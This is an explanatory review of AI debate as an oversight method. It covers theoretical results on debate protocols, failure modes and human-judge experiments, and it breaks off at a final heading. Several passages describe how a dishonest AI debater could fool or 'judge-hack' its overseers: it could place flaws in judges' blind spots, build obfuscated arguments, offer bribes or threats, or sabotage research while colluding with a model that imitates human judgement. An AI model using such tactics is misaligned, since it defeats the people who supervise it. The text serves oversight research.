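The PSPACE theorem assumes that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake in time. Critics of debate regard this as one of its main weaknesses. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for rules under which an honest debater can win without doing much more work than solving the problem takes.

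In their simplest version with this property, the debater writes out every step, the opponent names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For the 1,024 numbers, the debater would write down all 1,023 additions, and the judge would check the one the opponent named. The opponent no longer has to work out which branch of an enormous argument contains the error, because the debater has written the whole argument down.

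Some steps may require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a serious flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this judgement as an *oracle*, a box that answers questions without revealing how. If the whole task takes T steps, each honest debater needs a number of steps roughly proportional to T × log T. The human judge answers a fixed number of questions, however large T becomes. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

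People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a further theorem allows for random variation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The debater excludes one of the published studies, predicting that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the opponent disputes this prediction, human raters judge the study. The debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise the opponent wins.

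This theorem requires that small changes in people's answers don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable.

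Random disagreement among raters is therefore not an obstacle, but systematic error is. If three quarters of raters wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, the debater who predicts their answer wins, and the review leaves out the study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their theorems extend to an oracle that gets some questions wrong. They also assume that debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, which may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

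The remaining assumption is that the debater can write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. The later paper on prover-estimator debate calls this a significant sacrifice. In its software example, the coder would have to document every piece of code so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism. Many tasks may have no such argument short enough to write out.

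A result from the early 1990s shows that a judge can verify the answer to any question in PSPACE by putting cleverly chosen random questions to one powerful, untrusted system, so it is not obvious why debate needs two. But the proof needs an exact mathematical description of the task, and the theorem fails when part of the task is a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking in that setting by making two systems compete.

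### How much of the debate the judge has to read

A judge who can check every step may still be unable to follow the whole debate. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which a person could understand any three in a row but not the whole. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked how little a judge could read and still reach the right verdict. They defined *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) the judge must read from the question and the debate combined.

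Any calculation of fixed size can take the form of a circuit, in which each gate combines two bits into one. The debater writes down the output of every gate. The opponent names a gate whose output is wrong, and the judge reads that name, the gate's two inputs and its output. For a circuit with s gates, the judge therefore needs at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits.

For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, because 20 bits are enough to name any one gate. The debaters may have to write a very long transcript, but this count doesn't include the parts the judge leaves unread.

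The paper also proves that if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge needs to read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present 20 as roughly the number of bits the judge needs to read for such a question, however complex the problem is, but the upper limit they prove also depends on the size of the calculation. If checking a million-bit question took a circuit of n³ gates, that limit would be about 63 bits, which is still tiny. The paper proves that the number grows only in proportion to log n for every problem that debate can solve efficiently. Letting the judge choose what to read at random would save at most a few bits.

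These theorems assume unlimited debaters and a judge who follows a fixed rule without error. People can do that only for mechanical checks, such as whether two numbers add up to a third. A person usually needs the surrounding sentences to understand one sentence of an argument, and 23 bits is less than the length of a short word. Unlike the 2023 work, the theorems don't model human judgement, which the paper lists as an open problem, along with debaters of limited ability and judges whose rules the debaters can't see. For now, the paper supports the narrower claim that the judge's reading time need not grow much with the difficulty of the problem if an opponent can point to the right place.

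### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for an opponent who can't tell where the mistake is. Suppose a judge should accept a claim if most of 300 published papers support it, and a debater says 200 of them do. If the claim is false, no more than 150 papers support it, so the debater must have misdescribed at least 50. An opponent who picks one of the 200 at random has at least a 25% chance of finding one that was misdescribed.

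If the debater instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one misdescribed paper could reverse the majority, and checking one of the 50 at random might find it only 2% of the time. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the opponent can win immediately by showing that an argument is this fragile. They consider this rule natural when the evidence rests on human judgement, because nobody should trust a conclusion that one small misjudgement could overturn.

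*Fractional block sensitivity*, or ρ, measures fragility. Each supporting claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total of all the weights is ρ. In the example with 300 papers, it takes at least 50 errors to reverse the conclusion, so each of the 200 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/50 and ρ is 4. In the example with 99 papers, one error is enough, so each of the 50 supporting papers gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. The opponent picks claims in proportion to their weights. If enough claims are false to reverse the conclusion, the chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ.

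If a supporting claim is also too hard to judge, the debater has to support it in the same way, and this repeats for d levels until a person can judge one claim directly. If the opening claim is false, the debater loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose there are three levels, each claim rests on 99 others, and ρ is 4. The bottom level then has 970,299 claims, but each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false opening claim. About 290 debates, each ending with at most one human judgement, would expose it 99% of the time.

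The same calculation gives a very different result for the list of 1,024 numbers. One wrong subtotal is enough to make a total wrong, so ρ is 2 for each of the ten splits, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An opponent who didn't know where the error was would need about as many debates as there are numbers. Halving saved the judge so much work only because the opponent knew which half was wrong. Li and colleagues' rules don't require the opponent to know this, but they save work only when an argument can still hold despite some mistakes.

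Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better on the same problems if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions, because the number of questions needed would grow in proportion to ρᵈ under any method. They mention a 2026 construction by Chen, Kalai and Xi that needs only one AI system, but it works only for certain calculations, such as those whose result stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong.

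Their rules improve on the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the opponent estimates how likely each supporting claim is to be true. The newer rules protect against false answers on each question, rather than only on average over many questions, and make honesty the best strategy whatever the other side does. The older method's main theorem contained an error at first, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues fixed by changing their definition of a stable argument.

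The guarantee for an honest debater holds only if the debater can answer every supporting question and find an argument that isn't too fragile. Everyone must also agree at the start on how the supporting claims combine, such as by majority. The human judge has an easier task than in the other theorems, answering one small question at the end of each debate. But the theorem assumes the judge's answer is correct. If people reliably mistake a certain kind of weak study for a strong one, an honest opponent who picks such a study will lose the debate.

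## The case that debate magnifies a weak judge's errors

Debate can lead a judge away from the right answer as well as toward it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as amplifying whatever the judge brings to it. If a biased judge is willing to reconsider, an opponent can improve the verdict by pointing out the bias. But a judge who likes to hear the bias confirmed will reward the debater who confirms it, and training will then make debaters better at doing so. This reasoning underlies Irving and Askell's threshold model, the conjecture that debate improves the results of able judges and worsens those of weak ones.

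Irving and Askell call the model only an intuition and give two reasons to doubt it. The range between judges who are clearly too weak and those who are clearly good enough may be very wide. The threshold may also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Irving and Askell don't claim to know whether most people are above or below the threshold.

In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, the debaters argued about whether two classes in complexity theory, P and BPP, are probably equal. The layperson judging the debate had misunderstood the question and believed the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. For the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout, which solved the problem.

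### An argument of 100 steps

The threshold model treats ability as one quantity, but a simple calculation shows that the kind of error matters as well as its rate. Suppose that a sound argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and that the judge errs on 2% of steps. Assume also that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. If the judge checks every step alone, the chance of making no mistake is

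0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or about 13%.

Suppose debate narrows the dispute to one step. If the judge's errors are unpredictable noise, the judge gets that step wrong 2% of the time, so debate raises the chance of a correct verdict from 13% to 98%.

The result is very different if the judge always fails at the same steps, and a dishonest challenger has learned to predict them. The judge might, for example, go wrong wherever an argument depends on how rare a disease is. The challenger needs only one such step to dispute, and the chance that the argument contains at least one is

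1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

The judge errs on 2% of steps in both cases, but decides 2% of debates wrongly in one and 87% in the other. To bring the 87% down to 2%, the judge would have to err on only about 0.02% of steps, a hundredth as many. A challenger with partial knowledge of the judge would win between 2% and 87% of debates. If it could find a step that the judge gets wrong 30% of the time, it would win 30% of the time, whatever the judge's average error rate.

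The 87% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge got every step wrong in one argument out of 50 and made no errors in the rest, the challenger could win only 2% of the time. If the errors were spread evenly, with two in every argument, the challenger could always win. Real errors probably cluster somewhat, since someone who misunderstands a statistical idea is likely to misunderstand it throughout an argument.

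Even when the errors are predictable, the judge reaches the right verdict 13% of the time, the same as when checking every step alone, so debate no longer helps this judge but doesn't make their checking worse. Debate does harm a judge who had a better way to answer. Someone who would never check 100 steps, but whose general impression of such arguments is right 70% of the time, would have done much better without the debate.

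### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems in which both the debaters and the judges were human. They found several ways for debaters to cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. For instance, debaters could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano addressed this with *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adapt its answer.

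They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are false arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. An honest debater can show with a fast test that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which one, they could find the factors, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

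Whichever claim the honest debater disputes, the dishonest debater can split it into two claims about smaller ranges, and can keep doing so. The dishonest debater can also claim that there is an error somewhere in the honest debater's proof that the test works. The judge then faces two long arguments and two debaters who each say the other's argument has a flaw but can't find it. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost any step in the dishonest one.

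Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding a flaw in the proof is much easier than finding a factor. The physics problems worried them more. As far as they could tell, every problem they studied allowed an obfuscated argument, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long, and two that they wrote out less than halfway already had around 30 claims each. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim, which they thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

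Errors by the judge make such flaws even harder to detect. Suppose one step in 10,000 is wrong, the debaters can only pick steps at random, and the judge errs at random on 2% of steps. In 10,000 checks, the judge will reject about 200 sound steps and see the wrong step about once. The judge will therefore reject steps in the false argument at almost the same rate as in a true one, and it would take millions of checks to tell the two rates apart.

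An honest debater may have no simpler argument to offer. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often rely on concepts and instincts they have built up over many cases, and that an argument a layperson can follow may look nothing like the expert's reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar difficulty, in which a calculation may be short in a form that an AI system can judge but far too long to write out in a form that people can judge.

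Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope based on PSPACE had been too optimistic. They argued that if debaters have limited computing power, debate can only be trusted for conclusions in the class MA. This class resembles NP, except that the program checking the proof may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. The second debater would then add little to what a judge could learn from one written proof.

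### Estimating where the flaw might be

In the debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, an honest opponent had to find the false claim. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in 2026, requires only a reasonable estimate of where it might be. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The *prover* gives an answer and several claims that support it.
2. The *estimator* says how likely the claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
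3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The prover supports that claim with smaller claims, and the process repeats until a person can judge one directly.

If the prover named the right direction, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise it loses points. The estimator's score is the reverse. The rules measure the error by comparing the estimator's earlier figures with its later ones in every round except the last, which uses a human judgement.

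Suppose the prover makes ten claims and one is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and predicts that exactly one is false. If the prover picks a claim and argues that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, for an average gain of zero. The prover can no longer gain from a flaw that nobody can find, because the estimator doesn't have to find it.

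The same tactic could defeat a sound argument. For the argument with 100 steps, a dishonest estimator could say that each step is 99% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. The prover knows that every step is true but gains only 0.01 points by disputing one of the estimates. The theorem rules out such arguments with a *stability condition*. An argument has stability ρ if changing the probability of each supporting claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε.

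Li and colleagues also use this ρ to measure fragility. It is 4 when 200 out of 300 papers support a claim about the majority, and 100 when an argument needs all of its 100 steps. With d levels of claims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For three levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4, but 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100, which is far too small to guide training.

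If the prover can't find a stable argument for its answer, the method rejects the answer even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because the method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that software could check the mathematical steps of an argument, where one error can invalidate the whole argument, and that debate could handle claims based on many pieces of evidence.

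The theorem also has practical limits. The computing power it allows the estimator grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim per level, so ten claims multiply it by about a billion. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by describing how to construct one, but the construction requires the right answers, so nobody could carry it out. Experiments would need to test whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

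The theorem for prover-estimator debate, like the other debate theorems, treats the final human judgement as correct. If the human makes a systematic mistake, an estimator that gives the true probability loses points to a prover that predicts the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would like future versions to address systematic human error, among other problems.

### How true statements can mislead a judge

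A debater can exploit a judge without lying. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analysed a simple model in which debaters can only reveal true facts. The world consists of a long list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater reveals N features, and the judge revises their belief after each one. The judge does the calculation correctly but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. A debater is rewarded if their answer is closer than their opponent's to the judge's final belief.

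In this model, the right answer wins if it depends on at most N features, because either debater has time to reveal them all. If it depends on even one more, the debate can end with the worst possible answer.

One reason debate might magnify a weak judge's errors is that some answers take longer to defend than to attack. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all six of its parts are sound, and the judge starts out giving each part an independent 50% chance of being sound. The judge then gives the bridge a 1.6% chance of being safe. If the honest debater only has time to show that three parts are sound, that chance rises to just 12.5%, so the opponent can win even by talking about something else.

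On other questions, the judge keeps changing sides. If the answer depends on whether the number of faults is odd or even, each new fault a debater points out reverses it. A judge who thinks further faults are unlikely will be confident after each reversal, and the last speaker may win.

Debaters can also waste each other's turns. One debater raises a problem that seems decisive, and the other may need several turns to explain why it isn't. If the first debater raises enough of these problems, the judge runs out of patience before hearing the rest of the second debater's case.

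Developers can check for some of these failures without knowing the right answer. Kovařík and Carey suggest measuring how much the result depends on who speaks last. If the judge would finish at 30% with one order of speakers and at 70% with the other, then in their model even perfect debaters may give an answer at least 20 percentage points from the truth. But a small difference proves little, because the wrong side can win in either order, as it does in the bridge example.

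Debate does better in their model when each piece of evidence counts independently. The order of speakers then makes no difference, but a short debate can still mislead the judge. Suppose ten facts each double the odds that a claim is true, and two facts each make the odds ten times lower. A judge who starts at even odds and hears everything concludes that the claim is about ten times as likely to be true as false. If each debater has only two turns, the judge hears both strong facts against the claim and only two of the weak ones in its favour, and concludes that it is 96% likely to be false. The judge comes to favour the claim only if each side has at least seven turns.

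Kovařík and Carey left biased judges to future work, but warned that their worst cases might become normal with such judges. Their formula for independent evidence suggests that overrating one type of evidence is more dangerous than starting with a mistaken belief. A mistaken starting belief shifts the final odds by a fixed factor, so enough evidence can outweigh it. If a judge overrates one type of evidence, a debater can supply more of it. For example, if vivid anecdotes prove nothing but each one doubles the odds in the judge's mind, ten anecdotes multiply the odds by 1,024.

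Kovařík and Carey also considered tactics that their model leaves out. A debater might find the equivalent of a software bug in the human judge, or try bribes or threats, which can work even if the debater has no power to carry them out. Training that finds and exploits such flaws is called judge hacking, a form of reward hacking, and researchers have since observed it in trained systems. Kovařík and Carey mention holding a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly, but the judge might find that even harder to decide than the original question.

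### What a safety case assumes about its judges

Developers who rely on debate for safety need to show that their judges are good enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that would require. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results.

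They expect random errors to average out during training, so their requirements concern systematic error. An AI model would imitate human judges during training, so they need to limit both how far people's judgements systematically depart from the truth and how far the model's judgements depart from people's. The model might even misrepresent human judgement deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained.

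Trial debates could provide evidence about the human judges. In mathematics, researchers could compare verdicts with known answers, but success there might not carry over to questions without known answers. On those questions, researchers could test for familiar biases but still miss unfamiliar ones. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the systematic error would have to be. Even though they exclude questions that involve value judgements, they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

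A judge can also decide every small question correctly and still approve a false argument. A debater might use the same word with different meanings in two claims. A judge who sees only the claim at the end of the debate won't notice the change. Cross-examination could reveal it, but prover-estimator debate has none.

Buhl and colleagues assume that a system could concentrate its remaining errors where the judges can't catch them, to do as much damage as possible. Their sketch therefore covers only settings where a few bad actions can't cause serious harm. As an extra check, they propose holding several debates about the system's final research paper and using the paper only if it passes them all.

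The value of that check depends on the kind of error. Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of passing one debate. If the errors are random and independent, the paper has about a one in ten million chance of passing ten debates. If the errors come from flaws that every judge overlooks, the same 20% of false papers will pass all ten.

### Putting a limit on human error

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, accounts for the judge's mistakes in its mathematics. It studies a person questioning one AI system, with no opposing debater. The person accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. The main theorem assumes limits on how often a check can pass a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Under those assumptions, it caps the chance of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the AI system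 says and even if the rounds aren't independent.

Its leading example is a conference organiser who checks a schedule for conflicts by testing randomly chosen requirements. More checks make it harder for a bad schedule to pass, but they give the organiser more chances to reject a good one by mistake. Suppose a bad schedule breaks 5% of its 1,000 requirements, and the organiser makes independent errors on 2% of checks. The organiser would need 43 checks to reduce the bad schedule's chance of passing to 5%, and a good schedule would then pass only 42% of the time. An organiser who erred on 0.1% of checks would need 58 checks, but would accept a good schedule 94% of the time.

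The AI system's answers can influence what the person asks next, so the limits have to hold after every possible conversation. Choosing checks at random helps because the system can't steer them towards a blind spot. With one random check, the judge would be wrong about the sound 100-step argument only 2% of the time, even if a dishonest challenger knew every blind spot. But if one step were false, the check would find it only 1% of the time. Debate is efficient because the challenger chooses which step to check, but that choice also lets a dishonest challenger exploit the judge's blind spots.

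The theorem doesn't establish the limits on human error, so each application has to. The accompanying simulations used AI models in both roles, so they didn't measure human error. Making a question smaller also doesn't necessarily mean that people will answer it reliably. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could spot some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

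### Which problems direct questioning shares

Dropping the debate doesn't remove the judge's blind spots. A system that learns from direct answers can discover where raters miss errors and put its false steps there. It can also hide a flaw in an answer too long for anyone to check. Barnes and Christiano expect that when nobody knows the right answers, almost any reward will favour answers that sound plausible to human supervisors. An answer given without a debate could also contain bribes or threats.

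In debate, unlike in direct questioning, a sound answer faces an opponent who is rewarded for attacking it. Wasted turns and the last speaker's advantage also arise only when two sides compete for the verdict.

Having several people vote on each question can reduce random errors in direct questioning, but it takes far more judgements than debate. If three judges voted on each of the 100 steps and made independent errors, the chance of getting every step right would rise from 13% to 89%. That would take 300 judgements, while the debate takes one and gives the right verdict 98% of the time.

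When voting fails because all the judges share a blind spot, an honest debater might still help by explaining the mistake, but only if the judge finds the explanation more convincing than the opponent's reply.

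## Do people answer better after a debate than when asked directly?

The theorems about debate assume that the judge checks the last step correctly. Experiments are needed to find out whether people judge better after hearing both sides, and the results with human judges seem to conflict. Two studies from 2022 found no gain. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that debate worked better than consultancy, and a study from October 2026 found that debate led many people who had started with a wrong answer to the right one.

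### Short debates about a story the judge could open

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each using up to 500 characters and one to three short quotations as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

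The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question. All of them could open the story, but at 5,000 words it was too long to read in that time. Some judges got only the story, some also got both writers' quotations, and some got the writers' arguments as well. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had both fooled hurried readers and tempted people who had read the whole story. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

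The quotations helped judges answer, but adding arguments to them did not help further. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them, and these judges were about as accurate as the rest. Ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for right answers were not longer than arguments for wrong ones.

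Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because the two writers never replied to each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they had ten writers add rebuttals. They kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain, and the payments made this worthwhile at first for anyone less than 60% sure, and later for anyone less than 75% sure.

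| After the rebuttals | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, abstain below 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations and arguments, abstain below 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations only, abstain below 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations and arguments, abstain below 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

When abstentions are excluded, judges under the first payment scheme were right 81% of the time without the arguments and 78% with them. Under the second scheme, they were right 83% of the time either way. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a study with 16 judges could easily miss a gain of a few percentage points.

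Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers read a sample of the arguments and rated them above 7 out of 10 on average, and 90% of the rebuttals written for right answers clearly responded to the opposing argument. The questions may have been part of the problem. Some had one plainly true answer and one plainly false one, which put the writer defending the false answer at a strong disadvantage. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a good writer could make a fair case for either answer.

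### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues also used QuALITY, but didn't let the judges read the story themselves. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, to take turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn and quote up to 250 characters of the story. The software highlighted the quotes so that the judge knew they were genuine. In each round, the judge saw at most about 1.8% of an average story.

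The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average score, which for each debate was

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who is 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.15 before the deduction for extra rounds, and one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.32. The formula rewards judges for reporting honest probabilities and for stopping once another round is unlikely to teach them much.

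Judges answered correctly 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Debates were also 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text. When judges got a debate wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation in 46% of cases. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing their mind, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues inferred that more skilful experts would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

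They also tried GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in place of the human experts, and found no difference between debate and consultancy. They thought GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive well enough for the opponent to matter. The comparison between human debate and human consultancy is weakened by participants having different amounts of practice in the two conditions, since the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but only introduced consultancy in June.

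### AI debaters chosen for their persuasiveness

A few months later, AI debaters did produce a gain. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024) had GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model, argue about QuALITY stories that the judges couldn't see. Debates lasted three rounds and 900 words at most, and software marked which quotations appeared in the story. The researchers chose 21 human judges from 30 annotators for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well, without looking at their accuracy.

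These judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. Khan and colleagues expected people who could read the story to score at least 89%. Accuracy was 28 points higher after debate than under direct questioning, but the people answering directly knew only what they could infer about the story from the question and answers. The gain therefore measures how much a person can learn about an unread story from two opponents who quote it.

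Judges who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. Judges' confidence did predict their accuracy, however. When the researchers discarded verdicts on finished debates where the judge was less than 75% sure, 65% of the questions remained, and judges had answered 94% of those correctly.

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 versions of each argument and used another AI model, which couldn't see the story, to pick the version it rated most persuasive. They varied this procedure across four language models to create 20 debaters of different skill, which played a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, so a debater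 with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. Each debater got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for right answers was higher, and the gap grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. When each debater faced a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debaters were more persuasive.

With consultants, the researchers found the opposite, that judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. This can happen if consultants improve more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a consultant defends the right answer half the time, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when defending the right answer and 40% of the time when defending the wrong one. The judge is then right 70% of the time. If practice raises these rates to 90% and 60%, the judge's accuracy falls to 65%. In a debate,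 practice also makes the opponent better at exposing wrong answers.

This is the best early evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it has three weaknesses. AI models judged the tournament, so the trend may not hold for people. Choosing the best of a few dozen arguments is a much weaker search for winning tactics than training, which might find tricks that never appeared in a small sample. Finally, developers had already trained the debating models to be honest, and the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so the dishonest side may have been unusually weak.

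The result also depends on the quotations. In a separate test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell when debaters had to argue without quotations. It was highest when they could only quote, which suggests the arguments mainly helped the side defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct.

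### Debates about facts, with no hidden text

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment in which neither side had a document to quote. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable.

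Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. The judges were members of the public whom the researchers recruited online, all with English as their first language. As in the study by Rahman and colleagues, they gave their opinion before and after the debate:

1. The judge chose between two general statements, such as whether or not humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.
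2. The judge chose between the two specific statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The judge read a debate of three rounds, with up to 100 words from each side per round.
4. The judge answered a question that checked whether they had paid attention, then chose between the specific statements again.

Other participants went through the same steps but questioned a single consultant, also Claude Opus 4.5, which defended one assigned statement. Each participant took part in only one session.

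| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The statistical test for the gain uses only data from people who changed their answer. If debate had been as likely to correct people as to mislead them, the probability of a split as uneven as 19 to 4 would have been about 0.3%. After correcting for the study's many comparisons, Carro and colleagues report p = .028 for debate and p = 1.0 for consultancy.

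Consultancy made judges more confident than debate did, but not more accurate. It also changed their minds more often. After consultancy, 41% of the judges who began with a wrong answer switched, as did 44% of those who began with a right one. After debate, 35% of the judges who began with a wrong answer switched, but only 11% of those who began with a right one. This difference is the most persuasive result in the experiment, because judges who were unsure and guessed again would have abandoned right and wrong answers at similar rates.

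### How far the 16-point gain can be trusted

After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, seven more than guessing would produce on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. The experiment shows that debate improved these judges' answers, but doesn't establish that they ended up better than chance.

The low starting point partly reflects the balanced sample. When the numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs were uneven, Carro and colleagues randomly removed some from the larger group. In the debate condition, 45 of the 92 judges held the false belief. Their accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, and the other 47 judges' accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself after correction.

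These figures allow a rough estimate for a different mix of people. If only 20% of judges held the false belief, accuracy would rise from about 53% to 65%, a gain of 12 points. If nobody held it, the gain would be 8.5 points. The balancing therefore explains only part of the gain. Judges who began with the false belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate, so a developer who trained a system on their verdicts would, on average, reward the wrong side.

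The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than the two p-values suggest. The debate group's final accuracy was about nine points higher, but with groups of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in four. The debate group also improved by about 19 points more, which is harder to attribute to chance, but it started ten points lower and so had more mistakes to correct.

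Another limit is that the baseline is each judge's earlier answer. Some judges might have corrected themselves without a debate if they had thought about the question for a few more minutes, and no group in the experiment tested this. The consultancy group partly addresses the problem, since its members also answered twice and didn't improve, but half of the consultants were arguing for the false statement. A group given the same amount of time and no help would show how much of the gain came from the debate.

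The statements are another source of uncertainty, because the researchers wrote them without having experts check them. The researchers also assigned each debater a general position to argue from, so the debater defending the false statement about flight policy had to argue that reliable supersonic aircraft didn't exist. Someone who has heard of Concorde could easily reject that, and a debater free to choose a more plausible falsehood might have done better.

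To test whether people learned something they could apply elsewhere, Carro and colleagues had another 89 judges read a debate and then answer a different question on the same general topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as those who answered the debated question. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the figure was not significantly above chance.

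### Why the model judges did not gain in the same way

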